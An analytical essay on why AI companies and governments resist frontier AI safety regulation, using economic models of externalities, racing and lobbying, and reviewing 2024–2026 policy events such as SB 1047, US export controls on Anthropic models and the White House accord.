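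Now a legislature proposes mandatory tests that would cut the chance of catastrophe to 0.2% and cost the firm $20 billion. The tests would lower society's expected loss by $400 billion (0.8% of $50 trillion), but the firm's by only $8 billion (0.8% of $1 trillion). Since the tests would cost the firm more than they would save it, the firm opposes the rule, even though it agrees with the legislators about every number.

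| | Firm | Society, including the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Launch without the tests | +$90 billion | −$200 billion |
| Launch with the tests | +$78 billion | +$180 billion |
| No launch | 0 | 0 |

The tests wouldn't stop the launch or make it unprofitable. The firm opposes them over $12 billion, and if it wins, society ends up $380 billion worse off. It would drop its opposition only if it stood to lose at least $2.5 trillion in a catastrophe, which is 5% of the harm.

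Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, worked out when a single firm's incentives match the public's. The two agree only when

**D / L = 1 + C**

where D is the harm to society if the product turns out to be unsafe, L is the part of it that the firm pays, and C is the benefit to consumers as a multiple of the firm's profit. In the example D/L is 50 and 1 + C is 3. When the left side is larger, the firm launches too readily. In their simplest model, a firm earns its profit only if the product is safe. The firm in the example would then launch at any risk up to 1 in 11, or about 9%, while society should accept no more than about 0.6%.

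A firm can also be too cautious. If the worst possible harm were $2 trillion, the firm would pay for half the harm and receive a third of the benefit, so it would hold back some products that the public should want. The externality argument therefore applies mainly to catastrophes. It gives no reason to expect companies to be careless about ordinary defects that they would have to pay for.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extended the reasoning from one product to an economy with many sectors, in which society learns about the technology's risks over time. They found that adoption should start slowly and speed up later. Private firms have an incentive to adopt the technology faster than that because they bear only some of the harm from its misuse, as Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* explained. The published version of the paper concludes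 that a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if the damage it can do is large and grows with its productivity, whereas enthusiasts usually treat AI's power as a reason to adopt it faster. A plausible reason for the paper's result is that a more powerful technology makes mistakes more harmful, so learning about the danger first becomes more valuable.

One reply is that people learn about a technology mostly by using it, so slow adoption also slows learning. This makes sense for a product that its maker can withdraw after the first accident, but much less sense if that accident could be the $50 trillion one.

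### Racing towards a loss

Competition can push firms to take risks that are bad even for themselves. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that divide resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, the model assumes that firms place enormous value on being first and that a catastrophe is possible. As more firms enter in the model, each devotes a larger share to speed. Above a critical market size, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

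This can be rational, because a firm that quits may expect to lose even more. Suppose that five equal firms are racing, that AGI is worth $100 billion to the winner if all goes well, and that there is a 40% chance of a disaster that costs every firm $300 billion. These figures are simplified and don't come from the paper. Winning is then worth 60% of $100 billion minus 40% of $300 billion, or −$60 billion. But a firm that quits expects to lose $120 billion, because one of the other four will build AGI and a disaster would hit everyone. A firm that stays has the same expected loss from disaster, but it also has a one-in-five chance of winning, which is worth $12 billion, so it expects to lose only $108 billion. All five therefore stay in, although each would prefer that nobody had started. Quitting would pay only if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than four percentage points, and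 one firm among five may well doubt that it would.

The model supports several policies, though each helps only under some conditions. A firm that can credibly commit to moving slowly should lead its rivals to slow down too. A government project that puts safety first could have a similar effect. Limits on computing power can backfire when there are few firms, because a firm with more resources may spend some of them on safety. Having fewer firms also reduces the pressure to race, but it would leave the remaining firms with more money and political influence.

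Choi and colleagues describe a similar trap in the timing of a launch. Two firms can each launch now or spend one period testing. Suppose the tests are perfect, each product has an independent 10% chance of being unsafe, and a firm with the whole market earns $100 billion a period from a safe product or loses $1 trillion on an unsafe one. If only one firm launches now and its product is safe, it keeps 70% of the market when the other arrives. Their formulas then give each firm these expected profits over two periods:

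| | Rival tests first | Rival launches now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests first | $49.5 billion | $33.3 billion |
| Firm launches now | $55.7 billion | $44.5 billion |

Launching now pays better whatever the rival does, so both firms launch untested products. Each then expects $5 billion less than if both had tested. But when two firms' products are very similar and tests reveal little, each may prefer to wait and let the other discover the danger.

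Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate the effects of the contest for commercial leadership and the externality. He considered three labs moving from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If they followed the common rule that maximises their own joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4%. Removing the contest first eliminates over 90% of this gap in risk. If Gan removes the externality first, the contest accounts for a smaller share of the gap, and its average share over both orders is 65%.

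These numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the speed he had assumed, so it isn't surprising that the contest explains so much. His comparison of one lab's restraint with a rule for all labs is more useful. When one lab slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the safety. He applies the same reasoning to the voluntary agreement with President Trump. Its audits may lower the risk, but it doesn't limit speed, so each lab gains as much as before from going faster.

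A race explains why firms hurry better than it explains why they resist regulation. In the table above, a law that made both firms test first would leave each of them $5 billion richer, so a company that cared only about profit should lobby for it. Bueno de Mesquita himself notes that calls for industry-wide rules may come from firms that want relief from competitive pressure. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki, a senior scientist at OpenAI, who believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He may well have written this out of conscience, but a purely commercial company could also endorse the statement.

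Profit-seeking firms might still oppose a common rule if they expect it not to cover some of their rivals, especially foreign ones, or if it is stricter than the firms would choose together. Gan's common rule is based only on the labs' own payoffs, so the pace that suits the industry could still be much too fast for everyone else. Such firms should resist rules that reduce their profits to protect outsiders, even if they welcome rules that stop rivals from overtaking them.

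### A few firms against a large public

The public would gain far more from the tests in the first example than the firm would lose, but even in a democracy that is often not enough to get a measure adopted. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Members of a small group will organise when each has a lot at stake, but most members of a large group leave the work to others when each has only a little at stake.

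The tests would cost the firm $12 billion on balance, so it could sensibly spend almost that much to defeat them. Everyone else would gain $392 billion, but that is only about $48 for each of 8.2 billion people, and hardly anyone would read a bill or travel to a hearing for $48. The rule may therefore fail even though its supporters have more than thirty times as much at stake in total.

George Stigler, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), argued that industries also seek regulation, because the state can do things for them that they can't do themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. His theory predicts that established firms will prefer some kinds of regulation to others. The journalist Lovely made much the same distinction in *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* (August 2024), writing that a licensing system might favour established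 AI companies, but that no firm wants more liability.

Lovely also argued that industry spends far more than civil society groups. He reported that Zoe Lofgren, the congresswoman whose warning OpenAI quoted against SB 1047, had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capital. But her district covers much of Silicon Valley, so she would have had reason to listen to the industry even without the donations, and she may simply have thought the bill premature.

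Olson argues that the public finds it hard to organise, but it sometimes succeeds. Foundations and rich donors can pay for advocacy that no individual citizen would find worthwhile. Legislatures have passed many environmental laws over the objections of concentrated industries, often after a visible disaster. AI companies have a considerable advantage over the public, but they cannot always block regulation.

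### Who can afford to stay at the frontier

The arguments so far assume that AI companies pursue profit, which their founders often deny. According to the selection argument, the founders' aims hardly matter. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of computing power, and only large technology companies and investors can pay for it, and they need a return. A lab that might shelve a finished model for the public's sake is a worse investment than one that wouldn't, so the second lab gets more money and computing power, which attract researchers. A lab with other aims can survive by behaving as a profit-seeking lab would. Its leaders can tell themselves, perhaps correctly, that they do more good at the frontier than they would if they dropped out.

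People who argue that the profit motive decides usually cite OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The company's non-profit board, whose duty was to its mission and not to investors, dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft, which supplied most of OpenAI's money and computing power, offered jobs to him and to any staff who followed, and most of the staff threatened to leave. Altman returned within days. The episode showed that the board's legal authority gave it little power without the support of Microsoft and the employees. It's less clear that profit prevailed over safety, because the board never said that it had dismissed Altman over a safety decision, and employees were motivated by loyalty to him as well as by the value of their shares.

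Founders can also protect themselves from investors. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic has the power to choose most of its directors. While investors are competing to put money into AI, a popular company can choose those who accept its terms. Anthropic remains a frontier developer despite backing the Massachusetts reviews, which suggests that selection doesn't eliminate every departure from profit.

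Someone who believes in selection can answer that supporting a bill costs a company little, and may even raise profits if customers and recruits like it. A founder who controls a company also usually owns much of it, and so has a financial interest in its decisions. Still, selection seems to put more pressure on companies when money is scarce, rather than eliminating all those that don't maximise profit. Selling shares to the public, as OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to do, would probably increase the pressure.

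### Doubt as a political tool

Companies can also resist regulation by persuading people that the danger isn't real. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute raised this possibility in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), before there was much regulation to resist. He thought that most doubt about superintelligence was honest intellectual disagreement, but that people could also promote doubt for other ends. Yampolskiy later used this distinction, describing politicised scepticism as scepticism with motives other than greater understanding.

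Baum expected AI companies to have a strong financial reason to play down the danger, as tobacco companies once did. He thought a campaign to do so would probably succeed, because the subject is so uncertain and there are so many sceptics. Nobody in such a campaign has to lie, because a company can pay to publicise the views of sincere sceptics.

By May 2024, according to a Politico report that Lovely cites, technology giants, start-ups and venture capitalists were spending millions to convince Washington that fears of an AI apocalypse were overblown, and it was working. This matches Baum's prediction about who would pay and what message they would pay for, but it isn't evidence that they thought the message was false. Showing that would take something like an internal document in which a company accepted a risk that it denied in public.

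AI also differs from tobacco in that the heads of several leading AI companies publicly warn of the danger themselves, while investors and lobbyists express much of the doubt. A company can benefit from that doubt without expressing any itself.

Some critics instead distrust the warnings about superintelligence. According to Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, stories about superintelligence "perform very intentional political work", and governments have concentrated on speculative future systems. Lovely quotes a similar charge from Myers West of the AI Now Institute, who sees talk of existential risk as a way to prevent action on AI's present harms. Lovely answers that the industry almost unanimously opposed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophes. That is a good reply to the claim that companies raised the alarm to get laws about catastrophe, but a weaker one if they wanted the attention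 without any law.

### Ruin, reputation and customers

A catastrophe would destroy the company that caused it, so even a selfish company has a reason to be careful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when this reason is enough. In its model, two purely selfish firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits forever. When the risk is high enough, only restraint is stable. At intermediate levels the firms may either race or hold back, and when the risk is low they race.

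A calculation with their formulas shows what "low" can mean. Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year if both firms raced, and by 5% if both kept pace with safety research. Racing is then better for the two firms together unless its risk is equivalent to more than a 5% yearly chance of disaster. A 1% yearly chance wouldn't stop them, although it could be intolerable to everybody else. Fear of ruin therefore protects the public fairly well against likely disasters, but badly against unlikely, enormous ones. Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts. This is an argument for disclosure rules that selfish firms could accept.

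Reputation and lawsuits best deter harms that are frequent and have an obvious cause. If a chatbot gives a business customer bad answers, the customer notices and switches to another one. But if a stranger uses the same model to help build a weapon, the victims can't switch, because they were never customers. A reckless firm that runs a 1% risk of disaster also has a 99% chance of avoiding it and looking no worse than a careful firm.

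The most important objection is that profit and public benefit normally go together. Companies earn money by selling things people want, so a safety rule that reduces a company's revenue often deprives customers of something too. In the invented example, the public gains $2 for every $1 the firm makes. An executive who defends the company's revenue may therefore also be defending patients and other users, and may honestly see no difference between the two.

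A rule's effects on public benefits and on a firm's profits differ most when the firm is trying to beat a rival. Suppose the $300 billion of benefits in the example would arrive evenly over ten years, and a rival is about to launch an equally good product. If a rule delays only the first firm by two months, the public loses at most $5 billion of benefits, and probably less, since people can use the rival's product. The firm could lose the whole market and its $100 billion of profit. If the rule delays both firms by two months, the first firm loses only about $1.7 billion. Companies that resist because of lost profits should therefore dislike a rule that delays only them far more, while those that resist mainly because of lost benefits should dislike a rule that delays both firms more, because it leaves customers with no product for two months.

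### Making the firm count the harm

If firms resist rules because they don't pay for the harm, an obvious remedy is to make them pay. Choi and colleagues calculate that the best level of liability is D/(1 + C), or about $16.7 trillion in the example. This is less than the full $50 trillion because the firm also receives only a third of the benefits. An untested launch would then cost the firm $167 billion in expected damages, more than its profit. Testing would reduce the expected damages to about $33 billion and leave the firm with $47 billion in profit after paying for the tests, so it would run them without being ordered to.

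No court can collect $16.7 trillion from a company worth $1 trillion. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller disasters, because the company would pay regular premiums instead of facing only a remote threat, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect the company and charge less for safer models. Insurers couldn't pay for the largest disasters either. Competition is another difficulty. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes an aggressive race for market share among companies whose leaders frame the pursuit of AGI in existential terms. A company that thinks its survival is at stake may prefer to pay a high premium and keep racing.

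The government can impose a tax before a disaster happens, but the right amount is hard to set. Suppose it charged the firm for the whole expected harm to others, which is $98 billion once the tests have lowered the risk. The firm would lose $20 billion on the launch and abandon it, although society would have gained $180 billion. A lower tax could avoid this, but the government would need to know the risk and the benefits. Choi and colleagues cite work by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, who found that an ordinary tax on harm falls short because regulators can't observe what developers believe about the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman also doubted that taxes alone would be enough. Quartz reports that they suggested combining a tax with rules that limit the technology to lower-risk sectors until people understand it better.

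None of these measures fully removes the advantage of being first. Choi and colleagues conclude that direct regulation based on risk assessment, such as the EU's AI Act, may be necessary even if liability is set well.

The firms that would pay for any of these measures would oppose them, so people who hold this view also want limits on political money. Since 2010, US courts have protected unlimited independent spending on elections. Super PACs, political committees that may not give to candidates or coordinate with them, can therefore raise and spend as much as they like. Congress could still require them to disclose their funders faster and more fully. Even a strict cap would leave companies with other kinds of influence, such as the jobs they provide and technical knowledge that legislators lack. It would also restrict the wealthy donors who fund campaigns for safety rules.

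## Why governments hold back

Politicians don't earn AI companies' profits, and voters could punish them for a disaster that a safety rule would have prevented. Yet since late 2023 many governments have weakened binding rules on advanced AI, postponed them or decided not to make any. Four motives could explain this, and each would lead officials to resist some rules more than others.

Officials may expect AI to bring growth and better public services, which is the benefits explanation applied to the state. They would then probably oppose any rule that slows useful AI, foreign or domestic, but have little objection to rules that cause no delay. They may also want investment and jobs, which win votes mainly in the places that get them. If so, they would probably protect developers at home and worry much less about foreign ones. Gavin Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, is governor of California,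 where most of the leading American developers are based. Officials who depend on the industry's support are likely to oppose the rules it opposes, even those that would cost the economy nothing. Those who fear China are likely to oppose whatever slows their own country's developers and favour whatever slows Chinese ones.

When governments hold back because jobs win votes or because they want industry's support, the interest explanation applies. Rivalry with China is harder to classify, because national security benefits the public, but the fear of losing to China is also a convenient argument for a company that wants fewer rules.

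### What governments said they wanted

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US vice president JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" and warned against paralysing "one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) contrasts this with the two earlier summits, in Britain and South Korea, which concentrated on safety. Vance's main stated motive was growth. But he also attacked the EU's data protection law, under which regulators have imposed fines of up to $1.3 billion, and its Digital Services Act, under which they may fine Elon Musk's platform X. Neither law is about catastrophic risk from AI, so he was probably also trying to protect American companies from foreign regulators.

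Later that year, the leaders of the G7 countries issued a statement on AI that never used the word "safety". They wrote of AI's potential to "grow prosperity, benefit societies and address global challenges", and their main worries were the strain on power grids and the risk that some people would miss out. The US Department of Commerce's *The AI Prosperity Compact* similarly emphasises productivity, reindustrialisation and small businesses. The omission of "safety" is weak evidence by itself, since the G7 statement was about prosperity. But G7 leaders mentioned safety in 2018, in a document that was also mostly enthusiastic, and the group's 2023 code of conduct covered tests for biological threats. Kraus suggests that other leaders may have avoided the subject so as not to antagonise President Trump, who had just imposed tariffs on much of the world. If so, the statement is poor evidence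 of what those leaders thought about AI.

The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, refers to rivalry in its full title, which begins "Winning the Race". The plan also says AI "is far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", which is closer to the benefits explanation. Its recommendation to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk points to a motive outside the four. As Kraus explains, some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, so they may distrust a rule about bioweapons because of its supporters' other beliefs.

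The EU already had a binding law, the AI Act, and retreated by delaying parts of it. The Omnibus, a law that amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postpones the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These systems include AI that helps decide whom to hire or lend to, and AI built into products such as medical devices. The European Commission, which proposed the delay in November 2025, argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready, which is a fairly good practical reason. About 50 European companies, including Mercedes-Benz, Lufthansa and Philips, had also asked in July 2025 for a two-year postponement because they feared that Europe would fall behind the US and China, according to Kommersant's *The Information* (2026). The Trump administration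 was lobbying against the Act as well. The Omnibus also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, so it wasn't purely deregulatory.

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In September 2026, two years after Labour took office, the government's *Artificial intelligence update* still listed no bill on frontier AI, and a week later a parliamentary committee called for a comprehensive one. The government had meanwhile published an AI Opportunities Action Plan and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers publicly cite growth as their motive. Britain also joined the US in refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement, which suggests that it wanted to stay close to Washington, though it may have had its own objections.

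We can't tell what motivates officials from their stated aims, because almost any of these governments would talk about growth whatever its reasons. France's change of position is better evidence. In 2022, France proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models. About 18 months later, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules, and the three asked for voluntary self-regulation so that European companies could "emerge and carry our voice and values in the global race of AI". In the meantime, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, formerly President Macron's secretary of state for digital affairs, warned that compliance costs "could kill Mistral".

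This happened well before Trump's second term, so he can't be the cause. ChatGPT had also come out in the meantime, but it had raised fears about AI at least as much as hopes. The clearest change in France's situation was that it now had a company to protect, Mistral. This best fits the motive of investment and jobs, perhaps helped by O's connections. Macron had supported start-ups since his election in 2017, so he may have sincerely believed that helping Mistral would help France.

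### The rivalry argument

Governments that take the danger seriously can still fall into the same trap as racing companies. Suppose that the US and China each choose whether to keep safety rules or drop them. In this invented example, a country that drops its rules while the other keeps them gains a lead worth 6 points, and the other loses 6. Each country that drops its rules also causes 4 points of expected damage to both countries, because accidents and cyberattacks cross borders. The payoffs to either country are:

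| | Rival keeps its rules | Rival drops its rules |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps its rules | 0 | −10 |
| Country drops its rules | +2 | −8 |

Each country does 2 points better by dropping the rules, whatever its rival does, so both drop them and end up at −8 instead of 0. An official can reason this way without being greedy or doubting the warnings about AI. But the argument counts only against rules that one country adopts alone. It supports rules that both adopt, so anyone who makes it sincerely should want an agreement with China.

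In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) argues that a country should keep its rules even without an agreement. He calls the opposite view the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it depends on three false assumptions.

One assumption is that a lead lasts. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If a lead fades that quickly, it might be worth 3 points instead of 6. A country that dropped its rules would then gain 3 points of advantage and suffer 4 points of damage, so it would do better to keep the rules whatever its rival did.

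He also disputes that rules slow developers much. Clear rules can reduce uncertainty, and he credits environmental standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD. That overstates the standards' role, but one review he cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. Whether AI rules would have similarly small effects depends on how much delay they cause.

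He argues most strongly against the assumption that speed makes a country more secure. Without rules, he argues, hostile states and criminals get better tools for cyberattacks and disinformation. In the medium term, AI could help small groups build biological weapons that only state laboratories could once make. In the long term, countries would race to deploy systems that nobody can control. In the example, these harms raise the damage above 4 points, and a country no longer benefits from dropping the rules once the damage exceeds the value of the lead.

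His case about damage seems stronger than his case about the lead. A narrow gap makes a lead worth less, but it also means a delay of a few months could put China in front. Falling behind would matter enormously if the first country to automate AI research then pulled away for good, and test scores from 2024 can't show whether that would happen. American rules also do nothing about the danger from Chinese models. But a rule that delays only the public release of a model needn't hold back national defence, because the armed forces and intelligence agencies can use it in the meantime. The rivalry argument is therefore much stronger against limits on training than against tests before release.

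Abiri thinks the argument persists because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. He shows that companies use it. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" in its advice to the White House on the Action Plan. This doesn't show that officials who repeat the argument are insincere. Their policy on chips is a better test, because officials who mainly fear China should be reluctant to sell it the hardware for training advanced AI. According to Kommersant, the US lifted some of its restrictions on chip sales to China in late 2025. Supporters said the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, which is possible. But the decision is odd for a government that treats every month of its lead as vital, and it was profitable for American chipmakers.

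In September 2026, after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, according to Axios. Neither side agreed to limit anything, so the payoffs in the table stay the same for now. Talks could still matter because the two countries face this choice repeatedly. If each keeps its rules only as long as the other does, a country that drops its rules first gains 2 points once and then gets −8 instead of 0 in every later round. For that threat to work, each must be able to see what the other is doing. A channel for reporting incidents is a small step towards this, though far short of inspection. The agreement also makes it harder to claim that China won't discuss AI risk at all, which was already doubtful because President Biden and Xi had agreed to limit AI's role in decisions about nuclear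 weapons.

### When governments accepted delay

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to voluntarily show the government new frontier models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the US or worked for Anthropic. The two are the same underlying model, one of the most powerful in the world, but Fable has extra safeguards for general users. Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

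According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter contained no details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration, which found a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but Kommersant reports that many independent experts also thought all the latest models had similar weaknesses.

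The department lifted the controls 18 days later. In return, the company had promised to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had been making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). He kept the power to reimpose the controls.

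In a milder case, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Raj (2026) in *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6*. OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it was delaying the full launch at the government's request. It said this kind of oversight shouldn't become permanent because it kept the model from businesses and cybersecurity professionals who could benefit from it. Altman called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

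These decisions are hard to reconcile with the view that AI's benefits are too large to delay. By Anthropic's account, the government withdrew a product available to hundreds of millions of people over a flaw that might have been trivial. The companies' wishes did not decide the matter either. The administration may have been punishing Anthropic, with which it was already in a legal dispute. The request to OpenAI two weeks later makes this less likely to be the full explanation, although Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

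A more likely explanation is the kind of danger. Officials worried that foreign armed forces or intelligence agencies would use the models, and on the day the controls ended, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced AI to nuclear weapons. An attack using the models could come within weeks, and voters would blame the government for it. Losing control of AI, which many researchers fear, is less certain and may happen after the next election. On this reading, officials accept delay when the harm seems close and falls under national security, which is already their job.

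The June restrictions also left officials with their discretion intact. A safety law would bind the government as well as the companies. Officials would have to apply the same test to every developer, give reasons and perhaps defend them in court. The Commerce Department instead chose its own conditions and could change them later. Anthropic had said that it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A government may resist that kind of law to keep its discretion, even while it restricts companies quite severely. It could do so without being swayed by AI's perceived benefits or by campaign money.

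The restrictions gave other governments a new reason to hold back. According to Sobhan, some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said that Europe needed its own AI. That strengthens the case for sparing companies like Mistral from regulation.

Even so, the EU kept its toughest powers over frontier developers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models that break the AI Act up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. The Act requires the providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents. EU legislators postponed duties that would have burdened many European employers and manufacturers, but kept penalties that would fall mostly on a few American companies. Officials could have made this choice to protect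 jobs at home or to prevent a catastrophe, since the gravest risks come from the most powerful models. But keeping the penalties also put Europe's economy at some risk, because the Trump administration has threatened tariffs in response to foreign rules that it thinks discriminate against American technology companies. This suggests that legislators gave safety some weight, though a better test will be whether the Commission imposes a large fine.

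### The White House accord

Three months after restricting Anthropic's models, the administration chose to rely on promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. They promised four layers of checks, for which the White House announced dates in December:

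| Layer | What each company promised | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, and stop them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
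| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord has no legal force. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories wrote that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they would carry out the steps whether or not the law required it. Each company can choose its own auditor. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't set up a common auditor appointed by the government or a single method of testing.

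For the administration, the industry accord was a way to resist regulation, because it took the place of a rule. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance praised the government's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Not every signatory was resisting regulation, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both asking for federal legislation at the time. Congress was also considering the FRONTIER Act, which would make many of the accord's measures compulsory.

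The administration's preference for a promise over a law is hard to explain by a fear of slowing AI. If the companies keep their promises, a law with the same four layers would slow AI no more than the accord does. It would mainly affect a company that broke its promises. Someone who cares only about AI's benefits could still fear that the law would grow stricter or be hard to change as the technology developed. But the administration also had simpler reasons to prefer a promise. It could announce the accord at once, with the support of the industry's most powerful people, without giving up any of its own freedom.

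Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the companies' voluntary agreement to meet regularly to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs had already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Companies that want to slow down together may therefore need a law to protect them.

On 29 September, Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A few days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it, and its members include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The force's stated purpose is to keep America ahead of the world, but it must also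 report on AI's risks and opportunities.

The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to do its work. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force had asked the president's council of science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The report is due in about mid-February 2027. The administration was therefore at least looking into the risks that a safety law would cover, though it had already decided not to ask for such a law for the time being.

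Outside the government, much of the criticism concerned the auditors. In November, Desai (2026) asked in *Schellman CEO* who would audit them. Her company sells AI assessments and would profit from strict requirements for auditors, but the question is fair when companies pick and pay their own auditors. California had just passed laws creating a process for validating AI auditors.

On 3 December, about nine weeks after the signing, members of the task force met the companies to discuss how to carry out the accord. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House afterwards announced dates that require the companies to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls must be in place. The companies will write those standards themselves. The White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline.

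## Which laws the companies opposed and which they backed

Most of the companies that signed the White House accord had already responded to bills in letters, testimony and endorsements. If they object to delay, they would oppose bills that slow useful products and accept the rest. If they are protecting revenue, they would oppose bills that raise their costs or liability, and accept those that cost them little or burden their rivals.

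The prediction about revenue is not informative if it can be made to fit any position a company takes. A cynic can attribute opposition to a bill's expense, and support to a desire for good publicity or to hurt a competitor. To test the prediction, one has to work out from the text of each bill how much it would cost a developer and how long it would delay a product, before looking at which side the company took.

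### SB 1047 in California

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train, along with any version of such a model further trained at a cost of over $10 million. Probably no model then on the market was that large. The bill would have applied to every company that did business in California, wherever it was based.

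The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included the creation or use of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes by an AI acting on its own, if these caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Before training a model, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it had to assess the risks, take reasonable care to prevent critical harm and send the state a statement of compliance. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year.

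The vetoed bill would have let the attorney general hold developers liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The fine for such a violation could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, a first violation could have brought a fine of $100 million, before any damages.

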